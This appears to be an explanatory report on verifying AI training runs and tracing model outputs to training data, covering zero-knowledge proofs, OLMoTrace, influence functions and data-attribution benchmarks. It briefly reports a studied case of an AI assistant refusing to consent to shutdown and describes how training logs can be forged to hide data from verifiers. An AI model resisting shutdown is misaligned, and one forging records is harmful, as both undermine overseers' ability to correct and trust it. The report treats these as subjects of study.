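Re-running training normally means showing the verifier the data and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing this in a data centre that both sides trust, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using computers with no outside connection. Secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs could instead let the developer keep the data and weights secret. Either could also cover every update from the initial weights to the final ones, leaving no gap in which undeclared data could be used.

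With secure hardware, the training runs in a trusted execution environment, as in *Atlas*, and the verifier relies on the processor's signed statement instead of re-running the training. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that this protection slowed the answering of prompts by about 1–3% on NVIDIA's B200 processors, or by 30–40% with standard software settings. Part of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between processors, so a large training run, in which processors constantly exchange results, could slow down more. The verifier also has to trust the chip maker, which is difficult if the verifier is a rival government.

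A zero-knowledge proof replaces that trust with a mathematical check that convinces the verifier a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that a training update, applied to weights and data with specified hashes, produces new weights with a specified hash. The developer rewrites the update as equations over whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then issues random challenges, which values that don't satisfy the equations would fail with overwhelming probability.

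The obstacle is the amount of computation and memory the developer needs to produce a proof. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply short, low-precision numbers, whereas many proofs use numbers about 256 bits long. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one fine-tuning update of a 7-billion-weight model allocates 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and that this fits on one processor only because the software handles the layers one at a time.

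The table combines figures from Xia and colleagues with those from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware and with different settings, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One update of all the weights | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
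| VeriLoRA | One update of a small set of added weights | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion weights |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One update of a small set of added weights | Not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The model's loss on a text the auditor chose | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

VeriLoRA is the best guide to the current limits of proving training. Its proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the updates they cover, and proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates on its largest model would take nearly three days. At the same ratio, proving the 56-day training of Olmo 3 would take about 150 years on the same hardware. That run also updated all the model's weights, while VeriLoRA covers updates only to a small added set.

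The 131-second figure for zkLLMPoT is the sum of separately measured component times. The proof does not cover training data, but an auditor could use it to get a trustworthy loss for a text while the model's weights stay secret, which would help with membership inference.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for models with hundreds of billions of weights. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, while a device belonging to the auditor recorded the traffic between machines. The developer would then prove only the updates the auditor picked. The paper estimates that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has yet measured the complete system, and the design does not cover reinforcement learning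 or models that use only some of their weights for each token. It would also have trouble catching a single undeclared document, because it checks only a sample of the updates.

### Forged training logs

A false training log can still pass when a verifier re-runs the training it describes. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, showed how a developer could remove an item from the log of a model that had trained on it. For each batch that included the item, their software drew 200 replacement batches from the rest of the data and kept the one whose weight update would be closest to the original. A verifier who re-ran the forged log would get weights that matched the recorded ones within the tolerance for rounding.

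The method produced valid forgeries for at least 98.8% of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Kong and colleagues present such logs as a way for a developer to refute an accusation based on membership inference. But a developer could produce the log whether or not it had used the item, so the result also weakens the log as a defence. If a developer answers the newspaper with a log that omits the flood report, the log alone does not show whether the model was trained on the report.

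The models in these experiments had at most 5.75 million weights, so the results are weak evidence about large language models. The method also fails for outliers, because no other batch moves the weights in a similar way. An unusual document should therefore be harder to remove from a log than a routine one.

Choi and colleagues reply that their seed rule blocks this kind of forgery. Removing one document changes the hash of the dataset, which changes the seed and with it the initial weights and the order of all the data, so the forger can no longer choose convenient replacement batches. However, they argue only informally that nobody could find another dataset and seed that lead to the same weights. Their statistical test can also confirm only which segment a document belonged to, not which batch.

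Later work closes some of the remaining gaps. If a verifier can reproduce training bit for bit, as with OPEN-1B, the check needs no tolerance, and a batch that is merely similar fails. Publishing the dataset's hash before training, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, prevents the developer from rewriting the list after an accusation. The developer could still secretly train on the flood report, but any re-run of that update could reveal the undeclared data. All of these safeguards must be in place before training starts, so they can't help verify the logs of models trained without them.

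## Searching the training corpus for the text of an output

If an investigator has a copy of the training corpus and good reason to trust it, the most direct way to trace an output is to search the corpus for the output's words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present OLMoTrace, the first system that does this within seconds for the full corpus of a large model. A user asks one of Ai2's models a question on the institute's website and clicks a button. OLMoTrace then highlights phrases in the answer that occur word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them.

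The largest model the tool supported at launch was OLMo 2 32B Instruct. For this model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. Nearly all of this is pretraining text. The post-training data, meaning the example conversations and graded answers from the last stages, makes up about 0.03% of the tokens.

### A sorted index of the corpus

Scanning trillions of tokens for every phrase in an answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses a sorted index called a suffix array. A suffix is the text from any given position to the end of the corpus. If the whole corpus were "the river rose and the river fell", it would have seven suffixes, which sort alphabetically like this:

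```
and the river fell
fell
river fell
river rose and the river fell
rose and the river fell
the river fell
the river rose and the river fell
```

Sorting puts passages that begin with the same words next to each other, so the longest match for a phrase must be with one of its neighbours in the sorted order. For example, if an answer contains "the river flooded", that phrase would belong between the last two lines. Both begin with "the river", so the longest match is two words. Finding it takes only one lookup, however long the phrase is.

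The index stores the position of each suffix, not its text. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes the search engine underneath OLMoTrace, reports a total of 7 bytes per token. That comes to about 32 terabytes for 4.6 trillion tokens, and Ai2 keeps the index on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks. Each lookup repeatedly halves the part of the list that could contain the phrase, which takes about 40 steps. With two disk reads per step and an index split into 12 parts, the tool makes about 960 reads for each token of the answer.

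Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use, whose answers averaged 458 tokens. Finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average on a machine with no graphics processors.

### One answer, step by step

Suppose a model answers a question about the flood with the sentence "In the middle of the night the Harrow Lane culvert collapsed." For simplicity, we count each word and the full stop as one token, so the sentence has 12 tokens.

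OLMoTrace first looks up the longest match starting at each word of the output. A match must begin and end with whole words and can't run past a full stop or a line break. The tool also drops any match that lies inside a longer one. Suppose two matches remain. "In the middle of the night the" occurs in thousands of novels and news stories, while "the Harrow Lane culvert collapsed" occurs in the newspaper's flood report and a few other places.

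The tool then keeps only the most distinctive matches. It multiplies together the frequencies of a match's tokens in the training data and keeps the matches with the smallest products. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, rounded up, so here it keeps one. With invented but plausible frequencies, the calculation is:

| Match | Frequencies of its tokens | Product |
|---|---|---|
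| In the middle of the night the | 0.002 × 0.04 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.04 × 0.0002 × 0.04 | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| the Harrow Lane culvert collapsed | 0.04 × 0.000001 × 0.00001 × 0.000001 × 0.00001 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The second product is more than ten million times smaller, so the tool keeps the culvert phrase and discards the longer, more common one. An early version of OLMoTrace kept the longest matches instead. Switching to the rarest matches raised the share of relevant documents among those listed first from 57% to 64%.

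Next, the tool fetches passages that contain the phrase, picking ten at random if there are more than ten. Finally, it merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword score that gives more weight to rare words. The score compares each document with the user's question and the whole answer, so the flood report should rank above a budget paper that mentions the collapsed culvert once.

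To check whether the top documents were relevant, the team had an expert score them from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). It then tuned the settings using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, whose scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the expert's. GPT-4o's scores for the final version averaged 1.82 for the first document and 1.50 for the top five. It rated 63% of first documents as relevant, meaning a score of 2 or 3. The rest were about a broader topic or a different one. These figures may be slightly too high, because the team tuned and scored the tool on the same 98 conversations.

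Ai2 connected OLMoTrace to Olmo 3 when it released the family in November 2025, and added two improved 32-billion-weight models, Olmo 3.1, that December. Ai2 does not mention the tool in its overview of its November 2026 releases, which include the small Olmicro models. But the search software is open source, and anyone with a model's training data can build an index for it.

### A model that misstated its own cutoff

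Ai2's best example of a successful trace is an error by its own 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. The model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, according to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, but Ai2's description of the model gives the correct date as December 2023. *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data*, from The Decoder, reports that OLMoTrace matched the false claim to fine-tuning examples in the post-training data.

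When preparing data for its next model, Ai2 removed any example instructions or preferred answers that mentioned a cutoff date, according to its *OLMo 2 32B* (2025). Those mentions had come from synthetic data, which is text generated by other models for training, so the false date may well have been another model's cutoff. Such errors are common. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes research in which the cutoff dates models gave often did not match their actual knowledge.

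Searching for exact words suited this case because the error was a specific date in a stock sentence. The people who found the examples could also delete them, but the deletion wasn't a controlled experiment because the 32-billion-weight model also differed from the earlier one in size and in other parts of its training. Even a correct answer from it would not prove that those examples had caused the error.

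### Where word matching fails

If the model had written "The culvert at Harrow Lane gave way overnight", the distinctive match would have disappeared, and OLMoTrace might not have listed the flood report at all. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this weakness on code in which the researchers had renamed variables, scoring each search by how near the top of the list the true source appeared. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored between 29.7 and 45.3 points below another method, because every renamed variable broke a long match into short fragments that many files share. On snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable, OLMoTrace scored higher than the other method.

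Translated text is harder still to trace, because a Spanish answer based on an English article may share nothing with it except names and numbers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions in several languages and found little verbatim overlap in any of them. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in its decision. The decision is presumably only a few words long, so it could never contain much of the overlap, but it is the part an investigator would most want to explain.

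Matches can also be irrelevant. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025), the software developer Simon Willison describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The output included the false claims that he had co-founded a company and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace showed no source for either claim. It matched "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a page about a different man, and none of the documents it highlighted were related to Willison.

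When many documents state the same fact, a search can find plenty of matches without identifying a source. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model answered that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace showed ten documents containing those words, but the model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from hundreds of others that phrase it differently.

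A match may also have had no effect on the output. When the tool launched in April 2025, GeekWire reported that Ai2 had searched its own training data for the sum 36 + 59 and found it several times with its answer, 95. Anthropic had recently used this sum to study how its Claude models do arithmetic, and had traced the answer to calculations inside the model. GeekWire took Ai2's matches to mean that a model had possibly, even probably, just repeated what it had seen. The matches don't justify that conclusion, because Ai2 had not searched Claude's corpus, and a model that had learned to add would give the same answer whether or not the sum was in its corpus. A better test would use sums that the corpus does not contain. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output, or even as a citation for it.

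These methods only work if someone can search the corpus. Jiacheng Liu, who led the OLMoTrace project, told VentureBeat that companies with secret training data could run the tool internally, but outsiders would then depend on what the company chose to report. Some researchers search open corpora as a substitute. Ai2 describes a study of top-selling self-published books on Amazon, some of which contained a lot of text that a detector had flagged as AI-written. The researchers looked for rare phrases that never occur in the indexed web text and occur in very few published books. Finding many such phrases suggests that the text draws on books, but it doesn't identify the book or show which model was trained on it.

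### Searching by meaning

A search by meaning can find paraphrases that a search for exact words would miss. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search returns the documents whose lists are closest to the answer's. However, these documents can be about the right subject without containing the fact in the answer.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, built a test around this weakness. They had three language models write encyclopedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist. After removing near-duplicates and anything that might be real, they had a collection of 3,537 articles, which they called FakeWiki. They trained nine open-weight models on it, each with 1 to 8 billion weights. Because the facts were invented, the models could hardly have learned them anywhere else.

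Each article came with five questions that could be answered in a few words, which left little text for a search to match. The researchers also wrote paraphrases of each article and "anti-documents" that kept its subject, style and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answers. A search that matches only the topic will rank an anti-document highly, which the test counts as an error.

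The team asked the models each question plainly and in four disguised forms. The table shows the percentage of answers for which a method's top ten documents included a correct source, averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best of eleven standard searches | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
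| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

SteerFuse and ScoringModel are the team's own methods. SteerFuse combines an ordinary search by meaning with a measure of whether a document pushes the model's internal state towards the answer. ScoringModel is a small network that learns to tell true sources from lookalikes, including anti-documents. The researchers trained it on answers about 80% of the articles and tested it on answers about the rest.

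On the two models for which the paper fully breaks down its main results, MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two texts share, found a correct source at most 0.1% of the time, no better than guessing. This is limited evidence about word search in general. MinHash compares whole texts, so an answer of a few words will barely resemble any article, and the eleven standard searches did not include BM25 or a search for exact phrases like OLMoTrace's.

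Even the best method missed almost a quarter of the sources for plain questions and more than four-fifths for indirect ones, although it had only a few thousand articles and their variants to search. The OLMo 2 corpus has about 900,000 times as many documents as FakeWiki has articles. ScoringModel also needs training examples in which the true source is known. Li and colleagues had such examples because they planted the articles, but an investigator working on an ordinary corpus would not.

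The test also does not measure influence. The models' training text contained both the articles and the variants, apparently including the anti-documents. A model might therefore have learned a wrong date from an anti-document and repeated it, but the test would still count that document as a wrong answer. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports the answer, not as "a definitive causal claim".

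### Training a model to name its source

A developer could instead train the model to output the source of its answers. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave each of five datasets a tag and trained models on two versions of every example. One version was an ordinary question and answer. The other had a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The trained model adds a tag to its answer only when a developer includes the marker.

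The team started from two existing models with about 8 billion weights each. The datasets covered imaginary authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous technical knowledge. On questions held back from training, the models' built-in tags identified the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate small model trained to classify the answers was right about 98% of the time, so the built-in tags were no more accurate on this test than labels added afterwards.

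The tags had a clearer advantage when the researchers turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions and the models answered with a single letter. The accuracy of the external methods fell sharply, because a letter contains almost nothing to match. DebugLM still named the right dataset most of the time, but it also had access to the question, and a question about symptoms strongly suggests the medical dataset.

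So a tag can be wrong even when the researchers scored it as right. They compared each tag with the dataset the question came from, but did not retrain the model without that dataset to see whether the answer changed. Both models had already been pretrained on vast amounts of untagged text, which surely included medical information. If a correct answer about symptoms came from that text, the model would probably still output the medical dataset's tag, because it had no tag for pretraining data.

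Overlapping sources would cause similar errors, because the model may name either of two datasets that contain the same fact. Mo and colleagues tested answers that needed information from two tagged sources and reported success rates above 99%. However, they let the model answer ten times, counted a success if both correct tags turned up at least once, and did not penalize extra, wrong tags.

The tags also identify sources more coarsely than a search does. If all local news shared one tag, the method could not distinguish the newspaper's flood report from any other local article. The method worked with 199 separate tags for the imaginary authors, but Mo and colleagues leave open whether it could handle millions of overlapping sources. Adding it to a finished model also requires further training.

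The researchers point out that someone could also fine-tune a model to output false tags. A signed hash of the original weights would reveal changes made after release, but not whether the developer had trained the model to output false tags before release.

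## Estimating which training documents changed an output

Finding a document that matches an answer doesn't show that the document influenced it. The direct test of influence is to retrain the model without the document and compare the two models on the same answer. Researchers usually measure the change in loss:

influence = loss on the answer after training without the document − loss after training with it

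Suppose the model's loss on "the Harrow Lane culvert collapsed" is 0.8 per token, and a model trained without the flood report has a loss of 1.5. The report's influence is then 0.7, which means the report made the sentence more likely; a negative number would mean the opposite. Because retraining takes so much computation, training-data attribution methods estimate its result from a single training run.

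### The influence function

Most of these methods start from the influence function, a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over N documents. To see what a document z contributes, add a small extra amount ε of its loss, L(z):

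total = average loss over all N documents + ε × L(z)

Setting ε to 1/N has the same effect as adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes the document by cancelling its share of the average.

At the best weights, the slope of the total is zero. The extra term adds a slope of ε∇L(z), so the weights have to shift by some amount Δθ until the slope of the original average cancels it. The Hessian, H, describes how fast that slope changes as the weights move, so a shift of Δθ changes the slope by HΔθ. Setting HΔθ + ε∇L(z) to zero gives:

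Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Any measurement f of the model, such as its loss on an answer, then changes by its own gradient multiplied by this shift:

change in f ≈ ε × ( −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) )

The part in brackets is the influence function. It combines three things:

- ∇L(z), the gradient of the document's loss, has one number for each weight. It describes how the loss on the document would change if that weight increased slightly.
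- H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian, turns that push into a movement. Where the average loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the weights a long way, and where it curves steeply they hardly move.
- ∇f, the gradient of the output measurement, describes how much each movement matters for this particular answer. The small T only means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up.

The minus sign is there because training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss, which is against the gradient.

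A model with a single weight, θ, shows how the formula works and where it goes wrong. The model is fitted to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each number x. The best value of θ is the mean, 5. The measurement is θ itself, so ∇f is 1. Each loss has a curvature of 1, so H is also 1. At θ = 5, the slope of the loss for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence function is −1 × 1 × (−4) = 4. Removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts a change of −4/3, from 5 to 3.67. Refitting on 2 and 4 gives 3, so the formula underestimates the change.

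The prediction is off because the formula extends a straight line from the full dataset. The formula uses the curvature of all three losses, but removing the 9 also removes a third of that curvature. Dividing −4/3 by 2/3, the fraction of the curvature that remains, gives the correct change of −2. For a mean of N numbers, the formula always predicts (N − 1)/N of the true change, so with a million numbers the error is one part in a million. If language models behaved like means, the influence function would predict the effect of removing a single document almost perfectly.

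### EK-FAC and the size of the Hessian

Researchers don't apply the exact influence function formula to large models, for two reasons. First, the formula uses the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 10²¹ entries for a model with 32 billion weights. Second, the derivation assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Developers stop training large models before that point, and many different sets of weights would fit the data about equally well.

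Grosse and colleagues therefore settle for a narrower question, which is how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit the document slightly better while keeping its weights and other predictions close to the originals. They expect the answer to miss large reorganizations inside the model that retraining might cause. They checked their calculations against this narrower question, not against retraining.

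An approximation called EK-FAC makes the Hessian manageable. It treats each layer of the model separately and replaces the layer's table of curvatures with two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the full table would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables have about a million each. A final step corrects the scale of the curvature in each direction. In 2023, EK-FAC extended influence functions from models with 300 million weights to one with 52 billion.

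Grosse and colleagues still had to compute a gradient for every candidate document. They shared this work among dozens of questions at a time, but could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They also left out the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested leaving out these layers on a model with about 1.6 million weights, and the accuracy of the estimates fell from 0.612 to 0.523.

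One of the outputs studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the highest-scoring documents shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little else to do with it. In the 52-billion-weight model, the top document was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. This suggests that larger models draw on documents with a similar theme. The Hal scene is a plausible influence, but only retraining the model without it could have settled whether it affected the answer.

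### Grading the estimates

Researchers now usually grade attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score, which does involve retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it in these steps:

1. Remove a random portion of the training examples, often 1%, and retrain the model. Do this many times with different random portions.
2. Record each retrained model's loss on one test item.
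3. Predict each of those losses by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples.
4. Rank the retrained models by predicted loss and by actual loss, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Average the result over many test items.

A score of 1 means the two rankings agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the score is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of retrained models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the predicted ranking of five models swaps two neighbours, the score is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

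The score uses only ranks, so a method that made every effect ten times too large would get the same score. Random removal is also a poor test of how a method handles copies. If a corpus contains forty copies of the flood report, the chance that a random 1% includes all forty is about 1 in 10⁸⁰, so the score is almost no guide to what would happen if someone deleted the story altogether.

EK-FAC and another method, TRAK, did badly on this test. Ilyas and Engstrom compared them with retrained image classifiers and language models, and both generally scored below 0.4. On a language model with 2 billion weights, both methods did no better than guessing.

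### Documents that state a fact and documents that promote it

TrackStar made it practical to search a whole pretraining corpus for influential passages. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a model with 8 billion weights and all 160 billion tokens of its training text.

For each passage, TrackStar computes the gradient of the loss and divides each entry by its typical size, so that a few unusually large entries don't dominate. It then compresses the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. It uses an approximate Hessian, computed on the compressed gradients, to reduce the weight of whatever all questions of the same type have in common. Finally, it scales each gradient to the same length, because otherwise long and irrelevant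 passages tend to rank highest for every question. A passage's score is the dot product of its compressed gradient with that of the answer.

The compressed gradients for all 365 million passages take up 87 terabytes. Computing them takes a lot of processing but only has to be done once. Each new question then requires only one new gradient and a comparison with the stored ones.

Chang and colleagues tested the system on 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. They compared it with BM25, the keyword score that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, and with Gecko, which searches by meaning. For each method, they checked whether the top ten passages included one that stated the fact. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

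| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The keyword search was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages had over two and a half times as much effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90 points, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52 points.

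Many of the passages TrackStar ranks highly seem to influence the model by strengthening a general expectation. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was about the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Other results look like plain errors, such as a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded.

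This does not show that the model learned facts mostly from documents that don't state them, because the test adds a training step at the end instead of leaving a passage out from the start. If a model has already seen a fact thousands of times, one more statement of it may change little, even though the earlier ones taught the model the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happened with the most common facts. The test also favours methods like TrackStar, because a training step moves the weights along much the same gradient that TrackStar uses to rank passages.

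TrackStar also did poorly in a test by another team. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual question by asking how training on the output would change the model's loss on the training documents. Their method, DABGO, makes one copy of the model slightly better at predicting the output and another slightly worse, then ranks the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

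On a small model trained on Wikipedia, a training step on TrackStar's top passage changed the output's probability by 3.9%, compared with 133.8% for DABGO's and 1.6% for a random passage. Berdoz and colleagues ran TrackStar without its adjustment for the type of question, which may have weakened its results. They also retrained a small model on 2 million tokens of literary text, leaving out the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each of four outputs. Removing DABGO's top passages raised the loss more than removing those of BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. This test was small, but it directly measured the effect of removing passages.

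### Working backwards through a training run

MAGIC computes the influence function without approximating the Hessian. It gives each training example a weight that controls how strongly the example counts, sets every weight to 1, and calculates how the final loss would respond to a small change in each one.

The calculation starts from the finished model and goes back through the training run one update at a time. At each update, it computes how each example in the batch affected the final loss through that update. It then computes how the final loss depends on the weights before that update, and moves to the previous update. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all the updates that used it.

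The result is exact for a slight change in a document's weight in training, but predicting the effect of removing the document still means extrapolating in a straight line, as in the example of the mean of 2, 4 and 9. The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that slight changes in document weights have a steady effect, and ordinary training procedures often need adjusting to meet this condition.

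Each output needs its own pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a small image classifier, a pass takes about 15 minutes on one processor. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 cost an estimated $2.75 million, so at the same ratio, tracing one answer would cost about $8 million to $14 million.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to trace many outputs. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of outputs instead of a single one, so 50 well-chosen combinations can give rough scores for 500 outputs. The paper offers two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to recover the influence scores as closely as possible, while SPELL is designed to predict the effects of removing training documents.

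Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested whether MAGIC works on a model's entire training instead of only a short final stage. They trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and compared MAGIC's scores with the results of retraining. The table gives linear datamodeling scores from all three papers.

| Method and model | Training covered | Score |
|---|---|---|
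| MAGIC, small image classifier | 50,000 small photographs | 0.96 |
| MAGIC, language model with 2 billion weights | Fine-tuning | 0.97 |
| MAGIC, language model with 92 million weights | Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples | 0.995 |
| SPELL, same model, 50 passes for 500 outputs | Same | 0.39 |
| SPELL, same model, 100 passes for 500 outputs | Same | 0.55 |
| MAGIC, language model with 86 million weights | All 30,518 updates | 0.17–0.22 |
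| MAGIC, language model with 152 million weights | 100 updates | 0.86–0.99 |

Over the full run, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per update. Over 30,518 updates, this compounded to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to store. Capping the growth kept the scores finite, but they predicted the results of retraining little better than chance. MAGIC worked well over stretches of 100 updates, but in a test on the smaller model it scored −0.08 over a stretch of 400 updates with smaller batches.

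The near-perfect scores for language models come from fine-tuning or short stretches of training. The one attempt to cover a full pretraining run failed on a model several hundred times smaller than Olmo 3. Lee and colleagues tried only a few ways of stabilizing the calculation, so a better one may exist. MAGIC can reliably predict the effect of removing examples from the last part of a model's training, but nobody has shown that it can do so for a web page used near the beginning.

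### Pictures that survive the removal of an artist

Even a perfect estimate would be of little use if each document's true influence were close to zero. Dai and Gifford argue in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026) that this is often true of image generators trained on enough data. They studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left.

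Researchers avoided both retraining and approximation by building a diffusion ensemble, which consists of several diffusion models, each trained separately on a different selection of the data. At every step, the ensemble averages the models' predictions. To remove an image, the researchers switch off every model trained on it, so the output comes only from models that were not.

The difficulty is to do this without also losing other images. Dai and Gifford give each image a code of zeros and ones that determines which components train on it. With four components and two ones in every code, there are six possible codes:

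| Image | Code | Components that train on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 |

Switching off components 1 and 2 removes image A. Each of the other five images is still in component 3, component 4 or both. This works for any image because every code has the same number of ones and no two codes are alike. The number of codes grows quickly with the number of components, and 20 components would provide 184,756 codes. The same scheme can remove all of a person's or artist's images if those images share a code.

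The researchers then generated a picture, removed each image or artist in turn, and generated the picture again from the same noise. They call the largest change from any single removal the counterfactual radius. They measured it for 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and paintings. In 16 ensembles they removed one image at a time, in six all the images of one person, and in two all the works of one artist.

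The radius shrank as the training set grew, a pattern called attribution decay. In one ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, the training image closest to a generated picture was *Man in Prayer*, attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works produced a very different picture. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the training image closest to another generated picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left that picture largely unchanged.

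A larger training set also makes each image a smaller share of the data, which could explain the decay by itself. Dai and Gifford ruled this out by dividing the digits at random into 96 groups and removing one group at a time, so each removal took out about 1% of the data. The radius still shrank. It also shrank in models that follow text prompts, and when every image was used in training the same number of times.

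The same method can show when attribution by similarity is wrong. If a picture still resembles Jones's work most after everything by Jones is removed from the training data, his work cannot have caused the resemblance. Suppose the closest artist stays the same in 60% of cases when that artist is removed, and in 80% when a random other artist is removed. The estimated share of false attributions is then 0.6/0.8, or 75%. In the experiments, this share rose with the size of the training set.

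"Unattributable" here usually means that removing any one training image barely changed the generated image. For an exact test, the researchers used digits in pure black and white. They found that 14 of 3,731 generated images (about 0.4%) stayed identical, pixel for pixel, whichever training image they removed.

The results also may not fully apply to ordinary image generators. Dai and Gifford trained 24 ordinary diffusion models on the same datasets, but compared them with the ensembles only on image quality. On a standard measure, the two rarely differed by much more than a factor of two. This shows that ensembles make reasonable pictures, but not that ordinary models depend on their training images in the same way. Averaging may dilute something that only one component of an ensemble has memorized, whereas an ordinary model would reproduce it.

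The researchers checked attribution decay in ordinary models by retraining 1,282 separate models, but only on digits and only with between 256 and 1,024 training images. The radius shrank there too. Retraining provides better evidence, but the ensemble experiments were larger. MIT's *When AI art has no author* describes the ensemble as the first exact method for large-scale deletion. The method is exact for the ensembles, but applying the results to a commercial image generator assumes that it behaves like one.

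### Substitutes and duplicates

Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decay happens because large datasets are repetitive. If hundreds of landscapes contain similar hills and skies, the model can learn to paint these features from any of them. Removing one painting, or even all of one artist's work, then has almost no effect, although the paintings together taught the model to paint hills.

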